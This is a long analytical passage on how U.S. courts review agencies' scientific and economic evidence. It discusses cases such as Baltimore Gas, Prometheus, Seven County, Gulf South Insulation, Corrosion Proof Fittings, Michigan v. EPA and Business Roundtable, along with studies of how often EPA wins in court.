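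In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that Ross could reasonably reject that advice because the evidence was uncertain and the choice was his to make. But five justices sent the decision back because they did not believe his explanation. Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and his department had looked for another agency to request it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Voting Rights Act reason "seems to have been contrived". The administration later dropped the question.

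Department of Commerce v. New York is hard to use against a technical rule. Chief Justice Roberts said courts should not normally investigate officials' motives, and that an agency may have political reasons besides the ones it gives. Much of the evidence about Commerce Secretary Ross came from documents outside the original record, which challengers can obtain only after a strong showing of bad faith. An agency that chooses a cautious cancer model usually believes the chemical may be dangerous, even if it has not said how much of its estimate rests on policy. To prove pretext, a challenger would probably need evidence that officials had settled on the limit for some other reason and then asked scientists to justify it.

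President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directs agencies to disclose the data and models behind influential scientific information, document the uncertainties and how they carry through a model, and say how likely their assumptions are. Much of this resembles what the Red Book and Wagner had recommended. But the order also discourages precaution by telling agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise relevant to the decision. A senior official chosen by the agency's head oversees complaints that employees have broken the rules, so critics fear that political appointees will decide which science counts.

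An executive order cannot override a statute, so EPA must still follow, for example, the rule on the tenfold margin for children. By its terms, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court. Its effect on ordinary defaults is less certain, because a cautious assumption is not necessarily unlikely, and the linear model has considerable scientific support for many carcinogens. Wagner had criticized earlier efforts of this kind in *The "Bad Science" Fiction*, arguing that "good science" reforms are misdirected and could damage an already struggling regulatory process. In the hypothetical above, an agency following the order would publish all three estimates and say how plausible it found each model. It would still have to decide, based on its statute, whether to protect people against a risk of 2 in 1,000 that might not exist.

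## Deference at the frontiers of science, and how often agencies win

When an agency publishes the weaknesses in its evidence, its opponents can use them in a lawsuit. Government lawyers often respond by citing *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a prediction about nuclear waste that nobody could check. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Researchers disagree about how closely lower courts follow that advice.

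### The assumption that buried waste would never leak

Some of the waste from a nuclear reactor takes about 250,000 years to become harmless. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider a reactor's environmental effects, including this waste, before licensing it. NEPA requires agencies to study and disclose such effects but does not require a particular decision.

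To avoid holding the same debate for every reactor, the Commission drew up a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of a year's fuel for one reactor. The table covered land, water and radioactive releases, among other things, and the boards that ruled on licenses had to use its figures. In the final version, issued in 1979, the Commission assumed that the most dangerous waste would release nothing once it was underground and the site was sealed.

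The Commission did not yet have a site. It expected to bury the waste in salt beds several hundred meters down, and it called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". It acknowledged that a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging might let in water, which could dissolve the waste and carry it out. It thought this unlikely, partly because salt tends to reseal after some kinds of intrusion. Its staff conceded that nobody could rigorously verify the risk over such a long time, but they modeled how contaminated water would flow from a failed repository and concluded that the consequences would be insignificant.

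The Natural Resources Defense Council and New York State sued, and in 1982 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Commission. As McChesney (1983) explains in *Vermont Yankee Revisited*, Judge Bazelon reasoned that because the Commission itself agreed that the risk was uncertain, it could not treat the risk as zero unless it really was zero. He also reasoned that because licensing boards had to accept the zero figure, the uncertainty could never count against any reactor.

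### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. O'Connor gave three reasons:

1. The assumption had a limited purpose. Boards used it to weigh the costs and benefits of individual reactors, while the government was choosing a disposal method and site through separate programs.
2. Zero was a single figure in a table that overstated harm elsewhere. For example, the Commission assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape during the 6 to 20 years before the repository was sealed.
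3. The Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". A court reviewing such a prediction, as opposed to a simple finding of fact, "must generally be at its most deferential".

The argument about offsetting errors is the weakest. Overstating a release of gas over 20 years offsets ignoring a leak over thousands of years only if the leak would be small. The Commission had some basis for believing that, but only because of its staff's modeling.

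The limited purpose is a better answer to Bazelon. Every reactor adds waste to the same repository, so doubts about the repository might be a reason to license no reactors, but they are not a reason to license one and refuse the next. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, wanted the agency to address directly whether to license any reactors, instead of hiding its answer in a table of numbers. But he thought it "virtually inconceivable" that the table would change the result for any particular reactor.

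### The limits of "most deferential"

Lawyers often quote O'Connor's phrase on its own, but the facts of the case limit how widely it applies. The challengers objected to how the Commission used its forecast that safe disposal was likely, but they had not disputed the forecast itself. The justices therefore never had to choose between the Commission's experts and someone else's.

O'Connor also deferred only after finding that the Commission had disclosed and weighed the uncertainties. The record included more than 1,100 pages of written testimony and 1,200 pages of oral hearings, but she thought it far more important that the Commission's published statement listed the main risks and gave reasons for discounting them. Less than three weeks later, in *State Farm*, NHTSA lost because it had invoked uncertainty without explaining how the evidence supported its decision.

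McChesney found the outcome troubling because it apparently let an agency address a potentially catastrophic uncertainty only briefly. She suggested that agencies should have to examine uncertainties more fully as the possible harm increases, but accepted that NEPA did not say so, which makes her criticism one of the statute. A judge has firmer grounds for demanding a fuller analysis when Congress requires an agency to find a certain level of danger before it acts.

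The principle applies to decisions that restrict an activity as well as those that permit one, although the Commission used its forecast to help license reactors. O'Connor cited the Benzene plurality and Justice Marshall's dissent for the principle, and both had discussed how far courts should defer to a regulator that wanted to restrict exposure.

An agency gets this deference only on matters it knows about. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025), courts still defer heavily on scientific questions after the end of *Chevron* because they presume agencies have expertise that judges lack. A challenger might try to rebut that presumption by showing that the agency had no specialists in the field or that its leaders overruled them, though the census case showed that an agency does not always lose deference by overruling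 its specialists. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, judges are also not supposed to defer, even on science, when an agency's action affects constitutionally protected rights.

### Forecasts without good data

Agencies also make forecasts about markets and behavior, usually called predictive judgments. The Federal Communications Commission made one when it relaxed its limits on how many media outlets a company may own. An appeals court set the decision aside because the agency had little data on how the change would affect ownership by women and minorities. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). It held that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct or commission their own studies, and said that agencies normally work without perfect data.

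The FCC had at least tried to get better evidence. The legal journalist Amy Howe reports that it had asked the public for information and received nothing indicating that the change was likely to harm minority or female ownership. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That FCC Permissibly Relaxed Media Ownership Limits* adds that government lawyers had asked for special deference under the communications statute, but the justices applied the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test. Agencies with no such statute can therefore also rely on the decision.

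If an agency wants to restrict a new product and manufacturers do not provide the safety data it requests, *Prometheus* would help it defend a reasonable forecast based on the evidence it has. The decision would help less if a manufacturer had submitted a credible study that contradicted the forecast, because the agency would then have to address that study. *Prometheus* also does not excuse an agency from making a finding that a statute requires. OSHA, unlike the FCC in that case, must show a significant risk before changing its rules.

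### Seven County and the railroad in Utah

In 2025 the Supreme Court extended deference beyond scientific predictions. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railroad to carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin. The environmental impact statement that NEPA requires ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. But the Board did not analyze in detail the effects of drilling for the oil in Utah or refining it in other states, and the D.C. Circuit canceled the approval.

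The Supreme Court reversed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of the eight justices who took part, holding that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and contents of an impact statement. Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision* highlights his instruction not to "micromanage" an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The law firm Fredrikson notes that he also repeated the phrase "most deferential".

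Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains how this deference differs from that in *Baltimore Gas*. Justice O'Connor was discussing scientific predictions, but Justice Kavanaugh's deference covers nearly every choice in a NEPA review, including how much detail to give and which alternatives to study. Many of those choices mix law with fact. Kavanaugh even seemed to defer to the Board on the limits of its own authority, which is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, avoided that problem by reaching the same result without deference. She reasoned that the Board had no legal authority to reject the railroad over what others did with the oil, so it did not need to study those effects further.

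Kavanaugh relied heavily on the fact that NEPA is purely procedural. Columbia Law School argues that the usual arbitrary-and-capricious test should apply if a gap in an environmental study undermines a decision under another statute. Kavanaugh also said the question was "not close", so the case did not show how far the new deference goes. An agency defending a safety rule can quote him on technical judgments, but it should not expect the same deference on a finding of danger that its own statute requires.

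Less than a year earlier, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had suspended a pollution plan because EPA had not explained one assumption about costs. Four justices were in the majority both times. The decisions can be reconciled because the Board explained why it left out drilling and refining, while EPA said almost nothing on the disputed point. Still, it would have been hard to predict both results from the legal tests alone.

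### How often agencies win

In one of the best-known counts, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott sampled federal appeals court decisions across all agencies from several years between the 1960s and the 1980s. They found that judges upheld about 71 percent of agency decisions shortly before *Chevron* and about 81 percent the year after it.

Few of those cases involved rules. *Chevron, State Farm, and EPA in the Courts of Appeals* (Schroeder and Glicksman, 2001) reports Schuck and Elliott's estimate that challenges to rules made up 1 percent of the total in 1965, 12.3 percent in 1975, and 9.4 percent in 1984 and 1985. The rest concerned decisions about particular parties, so the overall success rate gives little idea of how a nationwide safety rule would fare.

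Schroeder and Glicksman studied EPA cases, a third of which involved rules. They collected every federal appeals court decision between January 1991 and August 1999 in which EPA was a party, excluding disputes about the litigation process itself. EPA won 227 of the remaining 336 decisions (68 percent), compared with 60 percent of 80 decisions from 1986 and 1987. The overall pattern of outcomes differed between the two periods by more than chance would explain, mainly because outright reversals fell from 35 to 21 percent. The rise in EPA's win rate alone could be due to chance.

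The same study produces very different success rates depending on what one counts.

| What Schroeder and Glicksman counted in the 1990s | Number | EPA's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All appeals court decisions involving EPA | 336 | 68% |
| Challenges to rules, counting only complete wins | 111 | 53% |
| Separate disputes about the meaning of a statute | 202 | 76% |
| Disputes in which the judges found the statute clear | About a third of the 202 | 41% |
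| Disputes in which the judges found the statute ambiguous | About two thirds of the 202 | 92% |
| Deliberate interpretations in 75 rules, most of them major, whether or not anyone sued | 132 | 94% |

Counting whole cases can understate how well an agency did. In one dispute over engine emissions, EPA faced at least six objections to its reading of the Clean Air Act and lost on part of one. A tally of complete wins would count the case as a loss, although the main rule survived.

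Most of these figures concern legal interpretation, and *Loper Bright* has made the 92 percent rate out of date. The 41 percent rate is not a good forecast of how agencies will do now either, because it comes from disputes in which judges thought the text was clear, and agencies will probably adopt safer readings knowing they will get no deference.

### What judges do with the science

In a 2011 article, the legal scholar Emily Hammond Meazell rejected both the theoretical and the practical case for what she called "super deference" to agency science. According to Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, she eventually gave up trying to explain how courts decided these cases and turned to what courts ought to do.

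Fisher and her coauthors thought a narrower sample might reveal more. They read all the court opinions on challenges to the science behind EPA's national air quality standards and examined the judges' reasoning rather than counting wins. In the early cases, judges said they would supervise the science but admitted they had no framework for doing so. Over the next two decades, EPA began to set out how it would weigh the evidence. Judges then reviewed the science more closely and coherently by checking whether EPA had followed its own method.

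On this account, a judge can combine deference with close scrutiny by checking each step of the agency's reasoning and leaving the final choice to the agency, much as the D.C. Circuit did in its 2026 soot decision. But one of the three authors worked at EPA, and they describe the air standards as probably a best case because the agency has respected staff scientists and long experience of litigation. If an agency were regulating an unfamiliar danger for the first time, judges would have no established method to hold it to.

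Judges' votes also vary with the party of the president who appointed them. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein studied appeals court rulings from 1996 to 2006 on decisions by EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to vote against conservative agency decisions than liberal ones, and Republican appointees did the reverse. The pattern was strongest when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Miles and Sunstein suggested that courts might need to soften hard look review, though they did not claim that politics dominated the votes.

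Differences in how Democratic and Republican appointees vote are some of the best evidence that more than the record affects the outcome. Appeals courts generally assign judges at random, so the two groups should hear similar mixes of cases, and the quality of the agencies' work is unlikely to explain a difference in their votes. Simple win rates lack the benefit of random assignment.

### What a win rate leaves out

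A company is more likely to sue an agency when it thinks the agency made a mistake, when a win would save it a lot of money, or when a delay would be valuable even if it lost. Because of this selection effect, the decisions that reach a court are weaker or more costly than average.

Schroeder and Glicksman showed that EPA's record looks much better when unchallenged rules are counted. They cite another study in which EPA won only 33 percent of 69 D.C. Circuit cases about its rules between 1993 and 2000. Its author concluded that EPA acted with little regard for the limits of its authority. To test that claim, Schroeder and Glicksman examined 75 rules for which EPA had prepared a formal cost-benefit analysis, including rules that nobody challenged. Only 25 went to court. EPA had made 132 deliberate statutory interpretations in the 75 rules, and judges rejected eight, or 6 percent. Some mistakes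 may have gone unchallenged, but these rules were expensive enough that companies had good reason to look for them.

Lawsuits are much rarer in some fields. Columbia Law School cites a finding that challengers took only one in 450 NEPA decisions to court between 2001 and 2013. The Supreme Court hears even fewer of these disputes, and the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* notes that the Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. That record reflects which cases the justices choose to hear, and what they think of NEPA, more than the quality of ordinary impact statements.

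Selection can also keep an agency's win rate steady when judges become more or less deferential, so a steady rate does not show that deference has stayed the same. Suppose an agency issues 100 rules a year. If judges are deferential, companies might challenge only the four worst rules and win two cases. If judges become less deferential, companies might challenge 20 rules and win ten cases. The agency wins half its cases either way, but the less deferential judges strike down five times as many rules.

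A success rate is still useful for estimating how a familiar type of rule will fare under review, as long as the courts, the statute and the kinds of challenge have not changed much. It is a poor guide to a rule unlike any that judges have reviewed. It also leaves out rules that officials never wrote because they expected to lose in court. Schroeder and Glicksman describe a study in which Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst concluded that a series of court defeats had pushed NHTSA away from setting safety standards and toward recalling defective cars. EPA was less able to cut back on rulemaking because Congress had ordered it to issue many of its rules, and it issued more rules in the 1990s than in the 1980s.

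## Product bans struck down for thin evidence of risk

In a few cases, judges have reviewed, item by item, an agency's evidence about a dangerous product. Most of these cases involve the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, or EPA's powers over toxic chemicals. Both agencies had to support their rules with substantial evidence and find an "unreasonable risk". Courts have read that phrase to require that the severity of an injury, multiplied by its likelihood, outweigh the burden on manufacturers and consumers. An agency can therefore lose even when the danger is undisputed, if it knows too little about what its remedy would achieve or cost.

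### Warning signs on pool slides

The Commission's first safety standard covered swimming pool slides. Adults who went down headfirst sometimes hit the bottom of the pool, because the body could rotate so that the arms cleared the bottom before the head struck it. The Commission found no more than 11 cases of paraplegia in six years, with over 350,000 slides in use. A trade association, the National Swimming Pool Institute, put the risk to users at about one in ten million. This is probably an annual risk, since about two cases a year would then imply about 18 million users, or some 50 per slide.

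The 1976 standard required new pool slides to carry signs warning of paralysis. It also recommended deeper water for large slides and, because children might drown there, required a chain on the ladder to discourage them from climbing. Aqua Slide 'N' Dive, which had made 95 percent of the slides, had asked for a standard because it feared a ban, but it challenged the signs and the chain. The Fifth Circuit set both aside in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC*.

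Although the injury was rare, Judge Roney (1978) wrote that paralysis was so terrible that almost any standard that promised to reduce it would seem reasonably necessary. But he did not find enough evidence that the signs would work. A member of the Institute's committee had tested an earlier version for two days and thought it would help, but few readers did more than glance at it. The Commission then rewrote the signs and did not test the new version.

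The Commission also lacked reliable evidence of cost. Its staff predicted that the standard would reduce slide sales by 20 percent over six years, but they relied on a consultant's report that arrived two weeks after the comment period closed. Nobody had asked buyers how they would react to a sign that mentioned paralysis without saying how rare it was.

Judge Wisdom agreed with the result because of the missing cost evidence, but he thought the Commission had shown enough about the signs. It had to show that they would reduce injuries, not prevent all of them, and some people ignoring signs does not mean that everyone will. He has the better argument, because with about two cases of paralysis a year, no test could have measured a fall before the rule took effect. A test could have shown only whether people read the signs and changed how they slid. But such a test would have been cheap, and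 the Commission had run elaborate tests on deeper water.

The majority's argument about the chain was stronger. A consultant had tried one at his own pool with his neighbors' children, and he apparently did not expect it to stop a child from climbing. If the chain failed, the move to deeper water might have prevented some paralysis but caused more drownings.

### Foam insulation and the 240 rats

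In 1982 the Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into the walls of existing buildings, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. The Commission had investigated 350 homes whose occupants complained of symptoms such as sore eyes, coughs and headaches. It also had a new industry study in which formaldehyde caused nasal cancer in rats. It estimated the cancer risk in three steps:

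1. Of 240 rats that breathed an average of 14.3 ppm of formaldehyde, 103 developed nasal cancer within two years.
2. Measurements in 1,164 insulated homes gave an average of 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation. The average in 103 homes without the foam was 0.03 ppm.
3. A computer model called Global 79 extrapolated from the rats' dose to the levels in the homes. It predicted between 0 and 51 extra cancers per million people who lived in an insulated home for nine years. The upper figure was the top of a 95 percent range, not a best estimate.

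The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Clark, 1983), objecting first to the measurements. Of the 1,164 homes measured, 827 belonged to people who had complained, so the sample did not represent the average home. The Commission's laboratory tests gave a similar result, but they used only nine wall panels, which had sat for months under black plastic in an open carport.

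Clark also objected to relying on one experiment. If 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed cancer, he wrote, the predicted risk would have changed drastically, and "to make precise estimates, precise data are required". But he was not persuaded that the foam was safe. Manufacturers cited 11 studies of about 10,000 workers that found no significant excess of cancer, but he accepted that such studies would probably miss a risk of one in 20,000.

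Ashford, Ryan and Caldart (1983) replied in *A Hard Look at Federal Regulation of Formaldehyde* that the rat study was unusually large. It used 240 rats at each of three doses and 240 unexposed rats, while the National Cancer Institute recommended at least 100 at each dose. A second study, at New York University, gave similar results. After 18 months, 10 percent of its rats had died with malignant tumors, compared with 14.5 percent at the highest dose in the first study. Federal agencies had also publicly adopted a policy of acting on one well-conducted animal study, so Ashford, Ryan and Caldart thought the judges had replaced the Commission's policy with their own. Davis was also troubled that the court itself had re-analyzed the science.

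The arithmetic supports their point about the rats. Twenty more or fewer cases would have meant 123 or 83 cancers instead of 103. If the risk estimate had changed in proportion, it would have gone from 51 per million to 61 or 41, a small change for a cancer risk assessment. Chance alone would produce a swing of 20 cases only about one time in a hundred.

A stronger criticism appears in the opinion's footnotes. At 5.6 and 2 ppm, the rats did not develop a statistically significant number of cancers. If risk were proportional to dose at all levels, about 40 of the 240 rats at 5.6 ppm should have developed cancer. Global 79 assumed proportionality only at low doses, so these results did not contradict it, but they left open the possibility that household levels were harmless. The Commission could have answered that Justice Stevens allowed cautious assumptions in Benzene if reputable scientists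 supported them, and a panel of 16 government scientists had advised it to presume that formaldehyde could cause cancer in people.

Clark's objection to the sample of homes is more convincing. Ashford and colleagues point out that the Commission had compared complaint homes with the others, matched by time since installation, and found no statistically significant difference. Using only the other homes would have lowered the estimate to between 34 and 40 per million. But those homes were not a random sample either. A Canadian study in the record found 0.054 ppm of formaldehyde in insulated homes that were the subject of inquiries, 0.04 ppm in randomly chosen insulated homes and 0.034 ppm in homes without the foam. The foam therefore seemed to add less than a third as much formaldehyde in the randomly chosen homes as in those that were the subject of inquiries. The Commission called the study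 invalid because it ignored the age of the insulation. That objection was reasonable, but the Commission could have resolved the question with its own random survey, and it never explained why it had not done one.

The court also rejected the finding about irritation. A scientific committee had estimated that somewhat less than 20 percent of people might react at 0.25 ppm, three times the average in insulated homes, but had not said how severe the reaction would be. Clark was right that this left the likelihood of harm in an ordinary home unknown.

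The Commission asked for a rehearing and later wanted to take the case to the Supreme Court, but Solicitor General Rex Lee declined to seek review. In a letter quoted in CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, he said his decision did not reflect disagreement with the merit of the ban. In October 1983 the Commission still described the foam as hazardous (CPSC 1983), but without a valid rule it could only monitor sales and complaints.

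### The asbestos ban and the cost of each life saved

EPA had much stronger evidence of danger when it banned asbestos, a fireproof mineral that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict a chemical that presented an unreasonable risk, but only through the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. EPA began work in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 ordered a three-stage ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of about $450 million to $800 million, or between $2 million and $5 million per life.

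In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban. Judge Smith, writing for the court, did not dispute that asbestos was deadly. He objected mainly that EPA had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation, without calculating how many lives labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost. He held that EPA had to start with the least burdensome option and consider the costs and benefits of each one before choosing a ban.

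The average cost per life saved also obscured large differences between products. Brakes and similar parts accounted for more than 102 of the 148 discounted lives saved. Smith pointed out that EPA's own estimates for some other products were far less favorable.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | About 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
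| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

EPA answered that the ban would save additional lives after 2000, which it had listed as "unquantified benefits". The court accepted that such benefits can decide a close case, but not that they can justify any cost. The category is meant for effects that an agency cannot measure even after its best attempt. EPA could have measured the lives saved after 2000, but it counted only 13 years of benefits, even though a worker aged 20 might remain at risk for more than 30 years after that.

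This criticism is sound, but it also undermines the figures in the table. If the pipe ban had kept saving lives at the same rate for 39 years instead of 13, at no extra cost, the cost per life would have been $14 million to $25 million. Smith called the true benefits unknown, yet relied on the 13-year figures to show that EPA had ignored costs. Those figures showed that EPA's analysis was incomplete, but they did not show that the bans were too expensive.

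Smith also wanted EPA to discount each life from the date of injury rather than the date of exposure. This matters for diseases that take decades to appear, because at 3 percent a year, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as about 0.4 of a death prevented today.

EPA's case was weakest on substitutes because it had refused to assess their dangers. A study it had commissioned from mechanical engineers warned that replacement brakes without asbestos might not be safe on vehicles designed for asbestos ones. EPA also conceded that making plastic and iron pipe, the likely substitutes for asbestos pipe, might cause about as much cancer. The court required EPA to compare the risks once someone produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the ban would save lives overall. It did not require EPA to test every substitute.

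The duty to analyze every milder option is harder to defend. The statute did require EPA to explain why a milder rule would not be enough, and the agency's explanation was brief. But EPA gave the plausible reason that no other agency could control asbestos at every stage from mining to disposal. A label on a pipe would not protect a worker who cut into it 40 years later. An agency can sometimes rule out an option for such a reason without calculating how many lives the option would save.

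### The law before and after 2016

EPA went back to the court to ask which of the first-stage bans survived, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1992). The court let EPA keep the bans on new uses of asbestos and on products that manufacturers had already stopped making. Rothschild (2024) writes that the law was long considered a dead letter, and that EPA did not try again to ban a chemical under it after the 1991 defeat.

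After the opinion, EPA could have tried again to ban asbestos brakes for new vehicles, since Smith said he might have upheld that part of the ban if the agency had properly considered milder options. But EPA had already spent ten years on one of the best-studied carcinogens in the world, and it could expect even more trouble with a less-studied chemical.

Congress removed the words "least burdensome" in June 2016, when it passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering cost. If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough to remove that risk. EPA considers costs, benefits and the availability of substitutes only when choosing the restrictions. This resembles the two steps Judge Bork set out for vinyl chloride. EPA no longer has to work through every milder option before it bans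 a chemical, but courts still require substantial evidence, so they could strike down a rule because EPA compared substitutes carelessly.

In March 2024 EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos American companies still imported. The rule covers brake parts, some gaskets, and the filters that some chlorine plants use, and it gives those plants five to twelve years to convert. Industry groups challenged the rule as too strict, an asbestos victims' organization challenged it as too weak, and the cases went to the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 EPA told the court it planned to reconsider the rule. It dropped that plan in July, which left the ban in force and allowed the litigation to resume.

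### Magnets and window cords

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's later cases show how an agency can repair a weak record. Small, powerful magnets are sold in desk toys and jewelry. If a child swallows two, they can pull together through the walls of the intestine and cut off its blood supply. In 2014 the Commission limited the size and strength of magnets sold in sets. A divided Tenth Circuit struck down the rule in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016).

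The majority objected that, in 90 percent of the injury reports, the Commission could say only that the magnets "possibly" came from the sets it was regulating. It also faulted the Commission for not explaining why injuries were already falling and for not estimating the magnets' value for teaching and research.

The Commission tried again in 2022 with a rule that covered more products but exempted magnets sold solely to schools, researchers and industry. This time it counted only injuries that it could clearly link to the products. There were more than 700 medically treated cases a year between 2017 and 2021, which cost society $51.8 million annually. Injuries from unidentified magnets cost another $167.9 million, but the Commission used that figure only to illustrate how large the benefits might be. Nobody had answered its request for sales data, so it tested a range of assumptions and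 estimated that the rule would cost between $2 million and $35 million a year.

In *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, decided March 3, 2025, a unanimous three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit upheld the Commission's magnet rule. Hobby groups argued that the Commission should have excluded cases in which a child swallowed a single magnet, which is usually harmless. The court replied that emergency-room records often lack such detail, and that hospital admissions accounted for $41.7 million of the injury costs. That amount alone would exceed the highest estimate of the rule's cost. The judges relied on *Prometheus* to excuse the missing sales data, and they rejected the argument that substantial evidence is a stricter test than arbitrary-and-capricious review.

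The 2016 decision led to a better analysis, but it probably also led to injuries. Cases of children swallowing magnets fell while the first rule was in force and surged after the court canceled it. The hobby groups said this was only a correlation and pointed out that children were swallowing more small objects of every kind. But the increase in magnet cases began in 2017, before the general increase. The judges could not have known this in 2016, but the later pattern suggests that many of the "possible" cases they discounted were real.

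The Commission did worse with another rule from 2022, which restricted the cords on custom-made blinds because young children can strangle in them. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC* (2023) because the Commission had not released the incident data behind it in time for comment, its cost-benefit analysis was flawed, and it had not justified giving manufacturers only 180 days to comply. The Commission should have known to release the data earlier, since it had lost the pool slide case partly because critics saw crucial evidence too late.

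## Flawed economic analysis, and what courts do with a flawed rule

The window-cord rule failed partly because of its cost-benefit analysis, which the Commission's statute requires for every safety standard. Other statutes bar an agency from considering cost, as the Supreme Court held in *Whitman* for the national air standards, and many do not mention cost. An agency has to work out from its statute's wording whether it must weigh costs, and a court may later disagree.

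### When an agency has to consider cost

*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) depended on the meaning of the word "appropriate". The Clean Air Act lets EPA regulate hazardous pollutants from power plants only if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding for mercury and other pollutants and said cost was irrelevant to it. The agency estimated that its limits would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could quantify only $4 million to $6 million a year in benefits from reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves, but the same equipment would also cut soot, which brought total benefits to at least $37 billion a year.

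The Supreme Court ruled against EPA, five to four. Justice Scalia wrote that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does "significantly more harm than good". He did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis or decide whether the soot benefits counted. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that EPA had considered cost later, when it set the limits. The majority rejected that defense under *Chenery* because EPA had said that cost did not matter to the decision to regulate, not that it would consider cost later.

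Where a statute contains no such word, the law is less settled. Several D.C. Circuit decisions before *Michigan* held that an agency need not compare costs and benefits unless Congress tells it to. Since 1981, presidents have ordered agencies to make the comparison for major rules, but companies cannot enforce those orders in court. Even so, an agency that relies on a cost-benefit analysis has to defend it. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit said that a serious flaw in such an analysis can make the rule unreasonable, though it upheld EPA's rule.

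### Shareholder nominations and the mixed evidence

The best-known example of a rule that failed because of its economic analysis comes from company law. A company normally sends its shareholders voting papers that list only the board's candidates for director. A shareholder with a rival candidate has to send out separate papers and pay for a campaign. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted three to two to require companies to include candidates for up to a quarter of the board's seats if they were nominated by shareholders who had held at least 3 percent of the voting power for three years.

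The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, relying on a statute that requires the SEC to consider whether a rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel, held that the SEC had not adequately assessed the rule's economic effects.

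The SEC's analysis was weakest on cost, which it neither estimated nor claimed it could not estimate. The Chamber had reported that recent election contests cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. The SEC replied that some boards might choose not to fight, and that few shareholders would qualify to nominate anyone. Ginsburg found no evidence that boards ever chose not to fight, and he pointed out that the number of contests does not affect what each one costs.

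The agency had enough information for a rough estimate of the total cost. It expected 45 operating companies a year to receive nominations, so if every board opposed them, the total would be between $36 million and $630 million. The range is wide, but the court wanted the agency at least "to hazard a guess".

The SEC had also contradicted itself. It cited letters predicting that hundreds of companies would face nominations when it described the savings on printing and postage, but assumed that nominations would be rare when it described the costs. And it never estimated how many contests under the rule would replace ones that shareholders would have fought anyway, so it could not know how many the rule would add.

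Ginsburg's handling of the research is more open to criticism. The SEC had concluded that the rule could improve board performance. One study in the record, by Elaine Buckberg and Jonathan Macey, found that companies where dissident directors won seats did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers over the next two years. The SEC discounted this and similar studies because of their methods, their scope or later research. It relied instead on a 2009 study of boards with some dissident members and a 1998 study of election contests in general. Ginsburg called these two studies "relatively unpersuasive" and held that evidence the SEC described as mixed could not support its conclusion.

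The SEC (2011) argued in its brief that it had made reasonable predictive judgments from the available evidence. Several scholars thought the court had replaced those judgments with its own. Cox and Baucom (2012) accused the court of usurping the SEC's authority to make rules, and Guynn (2013), in *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable*, wrote that the court's scrutiny appeared to go well beyond *State Farm*. These critics have a good case on the studies, because Ginsburg listed the SEC's reasons for discounting the unfavorable research but did not explain what was wrong with them. In *State Farm*, by contrast, the majority let NHTSA decide how far a field study of seatbelts applied to other drivers.

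But the SEC would probably have lost even if the court had deferred to it on the studies, because the judges needed no expertise to see that the agency had assumed many contests for one purpose and few for another. Fisch (2012) agreed in *The Long Road Back* that the rule was clearly flawed, but doubted that poor cost-benefit analysis was the cause.

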